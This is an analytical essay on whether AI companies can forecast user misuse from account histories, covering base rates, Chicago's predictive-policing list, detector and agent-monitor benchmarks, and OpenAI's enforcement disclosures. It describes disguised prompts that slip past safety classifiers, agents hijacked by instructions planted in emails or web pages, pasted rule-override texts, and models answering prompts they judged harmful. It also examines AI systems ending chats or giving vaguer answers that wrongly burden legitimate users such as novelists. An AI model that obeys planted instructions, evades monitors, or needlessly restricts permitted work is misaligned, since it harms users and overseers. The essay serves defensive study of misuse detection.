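If the rate among the other four-fifths is r, the overall rate is 0.2 × 3r + 0.8 × r = 1.4r. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, so r is 1 in 14,000, and the rate in the top fifth is three times that, or about 1 in 4,700. The company would flag 20 million people, of whom about 4,300 would misuse the model, and it would miss the other 5,700 misusers.

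This policy would fail even if all 10,000 misusers were in the top fifth, because they would still make up only 1 in 2,000 of the accounts there. The company would have to flag a much smaller group, and it would need evidence that scores at the very top of the scale are strongly linked to misuse.

No published study appears to have measured whether people with high misinformation scores misuse AI more often. The nearest work includes *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), which examines posts containing AI-made falsehoods on X, but not what the posters do in their AI accounts. An account that shares a fake image also may not belong to the person who made it.

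Other researchers have asked whether personality predicts dishonest uses of AI. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a review, describes two studies of cheating with AI. In one, a one-standard-deviation increase in narcissism, psychopathy or sadism was associated with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in AI misconduct. Kırcaburun and Özdemir (2026), in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, surveyed 491 adults about antagonistic traits, unethical uses of AI and addictive use. These associations are modest, and the survey relied entirely on self-reports. A link between these traits and cheating on an essay is also not good evidence for the link the company would need, between spreading misinformation and later misusing AI.

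A direct study would have to be very large. At this base rate, 10,000 people with matched accounts would include about one misuser, and a million would include about 100. If scores were unrelated to misuse, about 20 of those 100 would be in the top fifth of scores, compared with about 43 if people in the top fifth were three times as likely as everyone else to misuse AI. That difference is too large to put down to chance. It might be easier to start with confirmed misusers and compare their earlier posts with those of similar people, but researchers would still have to match the accounts.

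### Chicago's list of people at risk

The Chicago police tried something similar with gun violence in 2013, when they drew up a list of 426 people using a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The model counted how often a person had been arrested alongside someone who later became a homicide victim. It also counted links to victims who had been arrested with one of that person's arrest partners. Police staff made some changes, so the list wasn't exactly the 426 highest scores. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed what happened over the next year.

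| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to an earlier victim, not listed | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Arrest record, no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | about 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% |

People on the list were well over a hundred times as likely to be killed as residents with no arrest record. Yet more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year, and 402 of the city's 405 victims were not on it. It is accurate to say that the model was excellent at finding people at high risk, and also that it missed nearly everyone who died.

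People on the list were also no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it, and homicides in Chicago were already falling when it was introduced. Commanders had received little guidance on how to use the list, and most of them told officers to make more contact with the people on it. The model predicted who might be a victim, but the department treated those people as "persons of interest".

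People on the police list were 2.88 times as likely as comparable people to be arrested for a shooting, though this was a difference between nine people and five. The police told Saunders and colleagues that they had searched the list for suspects after shootings. This may have helped them catch guilty people, but it also means that a later arrest isn't independent evidence that the prediction was right, because the prediction may have helped cause the arrest. Bans would have the same weakness as evidence if an AI company's reviewers looked hardest at high-scoring accounts.

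Later versions of the model seem to have done better. According to its developers, 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence over 18 months. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.7%, because it covers a longer period and includes people who were wounded or who did the shooting. The closest figure from the pilot is 6.8%, the share of listed people who were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. A precision of 29% would be remarkable for an AI company, but Chicago started with people who had arrest records and violent contacts, a group in which shootings are far more common than in the city as a whole.

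### When it is worth acting on a weak score

A score with low precision can still be worth using for a company, depending on what happens after a flag and how bad it is to miss someone. Hospitals, for example, routinely screen people for diseases that most of them don't have.

A company could use the score only to choose accounts for closer review. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the million flags in the hypothetical example, the work would take about 84,000 hours, which is roughly a year's work for 47 full-time staff. A large AI company could afford that, but knowing what to look for would be harder. When a filter detects misuse, reviewers can read the offending conversation, but predicted misuse hasn't happened yet, so they may have only the ambiguous history that produced the score.

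A second stage helps most when it brings in new evidence. If a separate test also had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its mistakes were independent of the score's, it would leave 8,100 misusers and about 10,000 harmless people flagged, raising precision from 0.9% to 45%. Running the same classifier again would help very little. The service that Tuzhykov tested changed its decision in only 3.2% of cases over three runs on the same messages, so most of its mistakes would recur. Two different classifiers may also share mistakes if both react to the same alarming words in a crime novelist's drafts.

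Waiting can also provide new evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting instead of acting on every signal in networks where hackers are a tiny share of users. An AI company could similarly wait to see whether an account goes on to make clearly forbidden requests. That is safer for harmless users, but it relies on the company detecting those requests, and a user may do serious damage during the wait.

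Another option is to score only accounts that have already attracted suspicion. If 1% of them are misusers, 48% of the accounts flagged by a score that catches 90% of misusers and clears 99% of other accounts would be misusers. This assumes the same error rates hold in this group, which is doubtful because the harmless people a filter has flagged are likely to be security engineers, toxicologists and thriller writers, who are harder to tell from misusers than the average customer is.

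The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a simple version of Elkan's rule, acting makes sense when the probability of an offence is above C / (C + H), where C is the harm done by acting against a harmless person and H is the harm prevented by acting against an offender. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the company $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. For a $100 purchase, the company should refuse if the chance of fraud is above about 15%. For a $1,000 purchase, it should refuse above about 4%, even though most of the purchases it refuses near that threshold will be legitimate.

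In the AI example, there are 111 false flags for each correct one. Acting on all of them is worthwhile only if stopping a misuser prevents more than 111 times the harm done to each harmless user. An extra identity check that causes each harmless user $1 of trouble would need to prevent more than $111 of damage for each misuser it stops. A ban that costs each harmless user $200 would need to prevent more than $22,000. These figures are averages over everyone flagged, and accounts just above the threshold are less likely to belong to misusers than those with the highest scores.

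A response may prevent much less harm than a misuser does, because some scammers would pass the identity check and others would open a new account or switch to another company's model. Responses that seem mild can also burden people more than expected. A stricter filter applied to a million harmless people would refuse more requests from all of them, possibly for years, and they might never find out why. In Chicago, "contact" sounded mild, but it often meant police officers visiting people at home.

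A very severe harm could justify many more false alarms, but such harms are usually rarer. Suppose that 1 in a million users, or 100 people, are planning a killing. The same score would flag 90 of them and about a million others, or more than 11,000 false alarms for each correct flag. If society would spend $10 million to prevent a death, and each correct flag prevented one, it could justify a cost of about $900 for each person wrongly flagged. If only one correct flag in ten prevented a death, the figure would be $90. That might cover a short review by a trained person, but probably not a police visit.

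Severe harm is therefore a good reason to look at more accounts, but a much weaker reason to skip the steps between a score and a referral. The argument also depends on the score recognising severe cases. The 90% sensitivity in this calculation is very optimistic, because there are so few past examples to learn from.

Finally, harm may be concentrated in a few accounts, as fake-news sharing is on Twitter. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 misusers cause half of all the damage, and a much stricter threshold flags 60 of them along with only 0.001% of harmless users, or about 1,000 people. Ignoring any lesser misusers also flagged, fewer than 6% of the flags would be correct, but acting on them could prevent up to 30% of the damage. That could be a very good tradeoff if each flag leads to a careful review.

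This works only if the worst misusers have the highest scores. Chicago's model ranked people at high risk near the top, but most of the deaths were spread among the hundreds of thousands of people ranked lower.

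## Experiments with detectors of AI misuse

Researchers have also run controlled tests on users' prompts and the model's answers, the text that an AI company holds. Almost all of these tests measure how well misuse can be detected, which should be easier than predicting it. The results still matter for prediction because an AI company would build its account histories and labels largely from such detections.

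### Classifying single prompts

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised safety classifiers, which companies sell or give away for screening prompts, with general models such as GPT-4, which the researchers simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test used 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised to get past a filter.

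| Detector | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera (specialised) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper labels the first two columns the other way round. That seems to be a mistake, because the figures it labels as disguised match the averages of its separate results for plain prompts.)

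NeMo, which runs on the general model GPT-3.5, was the best of the specialised classifiers. It caught about as many plain harmful prompts as GPT-4 did but flagged more than ten times as many harmless ones. LLM Guard missed nearly every harmful request in ordinary English, apparently because it detects the style of known tricks rather than the harm itself.

Accuracy also depended on the type of harm. GPT-4 caught every plain prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 97% of those about malware, but only 70% of those about disinformation. There were only about 30 prompts of each type, so a single prompt changes the percentage by about three points.

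Models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked separately to classify them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of these prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. An account history that recorded only refusals would miss all of those requests.

The general models in this test are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have repeated it with current ones, but some 2026 results are relevant. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested nineteen general models on 49 disguised harmful prompts that had fooled a specialised classifier. The share of prompts caught ranged from 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, to 96% for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is unfair to the specialised classifier because the prompts had been designed to beat it, but the results show how much the choice of general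 model matters.

Newer specialised classifiers still flag a lot of harmless text. In *Exstill* (2026), a test run by the maker of one classifier, that classifier flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while three rivals flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 specialised classifiers and found that even leading ones failed on harmful requests written in code. Two of the leading classifiers had F1 scores of 0.35 and 0.30 on the answers to such requests.

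At these error rates, false flags accumulate over a user's history. If a detector wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless prompts, and its errors are independent, 53% of harmless users will have at least one flag after 50 prompts. If it wrongly flags 10%, more than 99% will. The error rates on ordinary prompts are probably much lower than in these tests, since few people ask a chatbot anything that resembles a safety benchmark. But a heavy user sends thousands of prompts, so one old flag on an account may be very weak evidence of misuse.

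### Judging a whole conversation

AI models increasingly act as agents that send emails, run code and use websites for a user. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 set-ups for monitoring such agents on about 6,200 artificial records of their work. In some records the user had a harmful aim, and in others an email or web page contained instructions that hijacked an innocent user's agent.

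Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 for the harmful users and 0.99 for the hijackings. Monitors that judged message content had an AUC of 0.52 for the hijackings, little better than guessing. Hijackings can add harmful acts to an account's history that its owner never asked for, so a risk score would need to exclude them.

The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before the agent had finished it. Every monitor did poorly on the harmful users by that standard. The researchers also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless records, far more than a company with millions of customers could review by hand.

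### Two detectors and 1.5 million messages

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors on users' messages from real conversations, whereas the tests above used prompts that researchers had collected or written. The dataset contained 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. One detector was a word list covering insults, threats, swearing, phrases that people use to override a model's rules, and similar language. The other used the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's moderation model.

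| | Moderation model flagged | Moderation model did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list flagged | 3,240 | 28,515 | 31,755 |
| Word list did not flag | 13,244 | 1,453,474 | 1,466,718 |
| Total | 16,484 | 1,481,989 | 1,498,473 |

The two detectors agreed on 97.2% of messages, but only because neither flagged most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which the detectors agreed (0.9721), and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had flagged the same number of messages at random (0.9683). That gives a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both detectors flagged 3,240 messages, about nine times as many as chance would produce, so their flags are related. But of the messages the word list flagged, the moderation model flagged only one in ten for harassment or hate.

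Much of the disagreement arises because the detectors are designed to catch different things. The moderation model doesn't flag an instruction to ignore all previous rules, because the instruction isn't toxic. A polite request for a racist joke doesn't insult the assistant, so the word list misses it. Two detectors designed to catch fraud would probably agree more often.

The word list's flags were also often wrong by its own definitions. When Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check a sample, it marked 82% of the flags for overriding the rules as correct, but only 12% of those for swearing, which had to be aimed at the assistant to count.

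If a company reviewed every account with five flags, reviewers using the word list would mostly see people who swear or paste in phrases to override the rules. Reviewers using the moderation model would see more people asking for hateful stories. Combining the detectors wouldn't help much. Keeping only the messages that both detectors flagged would discard about 90% of the word list's flags, and only 35% of the remaining messages were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others were erotica or roleplay with a lot of swearing.

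A count of flags can also exaggerate how much someone has done. The 6,403 flags for overriding the rules came from only 2,199 different texts, because people paste in ready-made ones. Trying a text circulating online may show curiosity more than a plan to cause harm.

Some flags depended on how the conversation was going. The word list flagged 3.16% of messages sent right after the model apologized, compared with 1.66% of other replies. Apologies often follow mistakes, so some of these users may have been annoyed, like the people who trolled after a hard quiz. Attempts to override the rules or bully the model into complying were most common in the first message, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. A history that counts both as "flags" doesn't distinguish users who came planning to break the rules from those who lost their temper.

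### Looking across a user's sessions

Misuse spread over many sessions can look harmless in each one, so a detector that checks each session separately may miss it. Several researchers have therefore built detectors that retain some information from a user's earlier sessions.

The simplest approach is to judge users by their most suspicious prompts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, created simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each. Their detector selected each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge the user from those. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC was 0.71 when it judged each prompt separately and 0.86 with this method. With a smaller model the researchers had trained for the task, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

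The researchers chose what share of a misuser's prompts would be harmful, and every classifier they tried produced more false alarms as that share fell. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the share for a typical real misuser, so the AUC of 0.86 may be far from what a company would get.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared three ways of reading a history, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used 54 artificial histories, 26 with misuse and 28 without. Half of the harmless ones were ordinary work, and the other half looked suspicious but broke no rules. In a second version of the test, another model reworded the misuse to make individual sessions look more innocent.

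| What the detector read | Misuse caught, first version | Misuse caught, reworded | Ordinary histories flagged | Suspicious-looking harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole history at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model caught no more misuse when it read the full history than when it read each session separately, even though every history fit easily into its input. It did better with a selection from the history, presumably because the selection left out much of the irrelevant material. A company that wants to use long histories may therefore have to choose what to leave out.

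The last column matters most to people with unusual but legitimate jobs. Even the best detector flagged 3 of the 14 harmless histories that looked suspicious, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 5% to 51%. Azarafrooz says the scores don't support claims about rates on real traffic.

### Magnet's checklist

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user instead of a selection of messages. Experts first list the components someone would need for a particular kind of harm, such as a template for a phishing email. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers, but not the user's prompts, and marks which components the user obtained. Magnet then adds any new marks to the user's checklist.

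If a harm has four components and a user's first three sessions produce the marks (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), the checklist reads (1, 0, 1, 0). Repeated marks for the same component count only once. Magnet flags the user when the checklist contains a set fraction of the components for any one harm. At a threshold of one half, it would flag this user after the third session, and a reviewer could see which components led to the flag.

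Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on a balanced set of 336 harmful and harmless cases. They compared it with a detector that judged each session separately and another that kept the 20 most suspicious messages.

| Detector | Misuse caught | Precision | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | about 3 of 168 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | about 7 of 168 |
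| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95.5% | about 6 of 168 |

The paper gives no false positive rates, so those in the last column are calculated from its other figures, assuming exactly half the cases were harmless. The paper also gives no precision for Magnet, so that is calculated from Magnet's recall of 75.0% and F1 of 84.0%.

Keeping something from earlier sessions made a large difference. Magnet and the 20 messages differed by only three percentage points, which is five cases.

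Six false positives out of 168 is a rate of 3.6%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 8%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one flag in 480 would be correct.

The harmless cases also seem to have been a mix of real ChatGPT conversations and failed attempts at misuse. That makes the 3.6% hard to interpret, because a company might want to catch someone who tried and failed. The paper doesn't report how many of the false alarms came from each group.

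Another weakness is that the detector and the labels used to test it measure similar things. A language model labeled a case harmful if at least half the required components were present, and Magnet also counts components. The test shows that Magnet can find components scattered across sessions, but not whether anyone would have used them. A trainer who teaches staff to spot phishing might collect the same items as a criminal, and Magnet is designed to ignore the reasons people give, because they can lie.

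Magnet's marks are permanent, which could be a serious problem for long-standing customers. Suppose each harmless session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly marking each of the four components, and Magnet flags anyone with at least two marked. It would flag about 5% of harmless users after 100 sessions and about 86% after 1,000. The error rate is invented and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but Isak and Dressman don't report a test on long harmless histories. They added harmless sessions to cases of misuse, which tests only whether Magnet still catches misusers. A company could let marks expire after a few months, but it would then miss people who work slowly.

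The test covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and home-made incendiary devices, and Magnet can't detect a harm unless someone has listed its components. It also assumes each person uses only one account.

### Forecasting misuse from harmless messages

Even Magnet works only after the user has obtained part of something harmful. The experiment closest to a true forecast is in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* by Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026). Their system, RECAST, takes a conversation that hasn't yet broken any rules and estimates the chance that it will break one within the next three turns. They built a dataset of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful.

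RECAST warned of 88.3% of the violations before they happened, 2.4 turns ahead on average, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. In conversations of eight turns or more, it warned of 93.2% of violations but raised false alarms in 19.3% of harmless conversations. This suggests that a longer history does not automatically make a score safer to use.

One of the paper's examples compares two conversations about preventing car theft. RECAST gave both a risk of 0.11 or less for the first four turns. On the fifth, the user in one conversation began asking about weaknesses that a thief could exploit, and its risk jumped to 0.85. The violation came on the sixth. RECAST therefore gave almost no warning until the user had started to change direction. On average, scores differed slightly earlier on, with harmful conversations at 0.21 and harmless ones at 0.06 at the earliest point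 compared.

Lin and colleagues also took their harmful conversations from collections of attacks on AI models, in which the attacker has a harmful goal from the first message. RECAST therefore detects plans already under way, which is different from predicting that a person who uses a model for homework in March will use it for fraud in October.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a user's harmless history can predict later misuse of an AI model. Such an experiment would score the histories of users whose behaviour has so far been harmless, then track who goes on to misuse the model, as Mu and Aletras did with tweets written before a first news repost. The nearest equivalent is still the forum study that predicted bans from a user's first ten comments, but it included comments that moderators had already deleted.

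The artificial histories can't contain early signs of misuse, because their harmless parts have no connection to the misuser. Brown and colleagues drew their simulated users' harmless prompts from a common pool, and Azarafrooz added unrelated harmless sessions around the misuse. The Chatbot Arena conversations come from real people, but the published data has no user identifiers, so nobody can link one person's conversations. An AI company could run the experiment on its own records.

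## What AI companies' own records show about finding misuse

OpenAI hasn't published an experiment like that, but it has described how it reviews accounts and released a few totals and case studies of some of the people it banned. It chose what to disclose, and the case studies cover only people it caught.

### From a flag to a ban or a referral

In the process OpenAI described in April 2026, software first checks what users write and do for signs of a violation. It uses classifiers, language models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden material.

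Trained staff then review what the software flagged. They read the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. They can dismiss the flag, decide the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

If a violation deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It doesn't explain how it decides that two accounts belong to one person. Mistakes seem quite possible, for example when a couple share a laptop and a bank card. Users can appeal, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a different reviewer handles the appeal or how often appeals succeed.

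Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user never mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. This flexibility may help OpenAI catch cases like the Tumbler Ridge account, which it flagged eight months before a shooting, but also leaves more to the reviewers' judgement.

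Because these reviews start with a flag, they can reveal little about first offences. The dismissed flags could still be very useful for training a risk score, because they mark people who looked suspicious until a human reviewer cleared them. A score that can't distinguish these people from the banned ones adds little to the filters OpenAI already has.

### What gave the banned accounts away

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024. The company's write-ups often omit what first drew its attention to a network. When they describe the evidence, much of it comes from outside ChatGPT.

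A scam network, apparently in Cambodia, sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator. In another case, the email address linked to a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Another group of accounts was producing material for the same fake news outlets as a Russian campaign that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

Outside evidence matters because many of the prompts are ordinary. OpenAI puts a meaningful share of the activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers, offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. But a few people in a romance scam network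 told ChatGPT that they worked as scammers, in one instance while asking for tax advice.

Even a prompt that contains a scam message is weak evidence against the person who sent it. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them. If the ratio is three to one, a detector that flagged all these conversations would be wrong three times out of four, and it would be wrongly flagging potential victims.

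### Three influence campaigns

Covert influence campaigns are the kind of AI misuse closest to the social media studies, because the misuse often consists of making misinformation. A campaign OpenAI nicknamed "No Bell" published pro-Russian articles in Africa, and another, "Fish Food", wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a third campaign, which promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute.

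| Campaign | Current prompts | Links between accounts | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Bell | Instructions in Russian from a manager | None reported (one account) | A lead from Meta, and an author who doesn't seem to exist |
| Fish Food | Plans for covert campaigns in Africa | Several accounts working for Rybar | Generated comments matching posts on X and Telegram |
| Burke Institute | Orders to hide signs that the writers were Russian | Two operators working on the same Telegram channel | Promotional posts on five services, and a website full of copied articles |

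OpenAI's investigation of the No Bell campaign started with a lead from Meta. Many of the campaign's articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Investigators found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's old profile.

The prompts also contained some evidence. The user explained that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. But without the evidence from Facebook and the news sites, this user could have passed for a prolific political columnist working for a Russian editor.

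The Fish Food case shows how the same prompt can be innocent or deceptive. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets at once, as a campaign manager might do to compare wordings. OpenAI then found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, which made them look like the opinions of six unrelated people. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers had 57, so audience size depended much more on who posted the text than on what ChatGPT had written.

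The Burke Institute case is the best example of a link between accounts. OpenAI found one operator writing posts for a German-language Telegram channel and a second making logos for that channel and about a dozen others. Neither job is suspicious by itself, but both operators also worked on material about the institute, whose website claimed to have experts such as Noam Chomsky. Investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere.

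A misinformation score based on past posts would have been only limited help in finding these people. Some campaigns used accounts with almost no history. In another case in the February report, a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader ran six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, all registered within two days of each other. Rybar had a long public record, but everyone who followed the subject already knew about Rybar.

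The score could also have flagged the wrong people. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America, which it calls "Dark Clark". The campaign ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently had no idea they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith. If a company matched its users to the centre's staff and publications, it might flag these researchers and miss the people directing them.

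Dark Clark also suggests that how much someone misuses a model is a poor measure of harm. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material with it. Yet OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Ranking users by number of harmful outputs, as Twitter accounts were ranked by low-credibility posts, could have placed these operators well below an ineffective spammer.

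In all of these cases, OpenAI was looking at campaigns already under way. The reports contain no example of OpenAI picking out an account from harmless activity before its user turned to misuse. That is weak evidence about whether such a forecast is possible, because threat reports cover attacks rather than people who might later attempt them.

### Over 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It disclosed little else, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The announcement doesn't include the countries involved, the number of arrests, a figure for any earlier quarter, the number of users or conversations from which the referrals came, or an error rate.

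The total doesn't show how good the reviewers' judgement is. They are doing extremely well if 150 of the 200 people were planning violence, but if only 10 were, the police have received reports about 190 people who weren't going to hurt anyone. OpenAI may not know which is closer to the truth, because when officers visit someone and no attack follows, either the visit prevented it or there was never going to be one.

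OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who, according to Rijo, is accused of spending two months telling ChatGPT about plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

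Counting back 54 days puts the arrest around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from July to September. It may still have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. That objection is reasonable whatever the facts of this case, because a sentence can look very different if it answers a leading question or belongs to a story that the user and the model were writing together.

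OpenAI's other totals measure different things. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| Type of report or request | Number |
|---|---|
| Child-safety reports from OpenAI to NCMEC, a US clearing house | 126,597 |
| Government requests for account information without content | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency government requests | 28 |

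The child-safety reports average about 700 a day, and the referrals a little over two. Some of this gap may exist because software can identify known images by matching them to a list, while a person has to interpret a threat. The government requests differ from the referrals in that the authorities contacted OpenAI, rather than the other way around.

The same page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, which would help but could be misread. If a company bans 100,000 accounts, 4,000 users appeal and 400 win, the company has reversed 10% of the appealed bans and 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because many innocent people won't bother to appeal when they can open another account in five minutes, and some scammers will appeal since they have nothing to lose. To estimate the error rate, the company could have new reviewers examine a random sample of bans without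 telling them the original decision.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, Google or Microsoft would be even harder. If one company blocks fake sign-ups before they become accounts and another bans them an hour after they open accounts, the second will report far more bans even if both face the same people.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering the second half of 2026. It will contain "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing bans, referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* argues that AI companies should make threat reporting routine, as social media companies have done. Publishing the same figures each time would probably be more useful than adding case studies, because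 outsiders could then see whether the error rate was rising or falling.

### Predictions that already affect users

OpenAI's October announcement also brings the company closer to acting on predictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will respond more cautiously to requests for information that could be misused. For example, someone who has spent a week writing about hurting a colleague might get a vaguer answer to a question about door locks.

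An account risk score would work in much the same way, with past conversations limiting ChatGPT's answer to a question it would otherwise answer in full. OpenAI said the changes would begin rolling out within weeks. It hasn't defined a warning sign and says it is still working on how to recognise one reliably.

A vaguer answer does little harm, so by Elkan's rule it can be worth giving even when the chance of violence is low. But the consequences for the user can build up. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and if this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

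Consider a crime novelist who has 200 chats about murders. Suppose the system wrongly ends 1% of such chats, its mistakes are independent, and two ended chats are enough for a pause. (All three assumptions are invented.) The chance of at least two mistakes is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.60

The novelist is more likely than not to lose access for a while, even though the system classifies 99% of these chats correctly. A human reviewer could prevent most such suspensions by checking the earlier chats before pausing the account.

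Age prediction affects users who have shown no warning signs. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give under-18s less practical information about weapons. Bot Mutiny adds that this will apply even when they show no sign of violent intent. It also reports that OpenAI has published no figures on how many adults it wrongly treats as minors. Those adults can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

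Predicting age is much easier than predicting misuse because minors are common. If 10% of accounts belong to minors, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults, two-thirds of its flags will be correct. If one account in 10,000 belonged to a misuser, about one in 550 flags from a misuse score with the same error rates would be correct.

The remedy also reveals only one kind of error, because adults who get the teenage version have a reason to complain and teenagers who get the adult version don't. If OpenAI used successful age checks to measure its accuracy, it would learn about the adults it had misclassified and almost nothing about the teenagers it had missed. Appeals against a risk score would have the same limitation, since users wrongly rated as harmless have no reason to appeal.

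Teenagers may also face consequences at home. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that, since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account for breaking its rules on violence. The alert could bring help to a teenager who needs it, but it also makes a mistaken ban more serious than losing access to a chatbot.

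Some restrictions avoid these problems because they don't require a prediction, so nobody is wrongly identified as dangerous. OpenAI is reducing the detail that ChatGPT gives everyone about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This means that historians, journalists and worried parents with good reasons to ask also get less detail.

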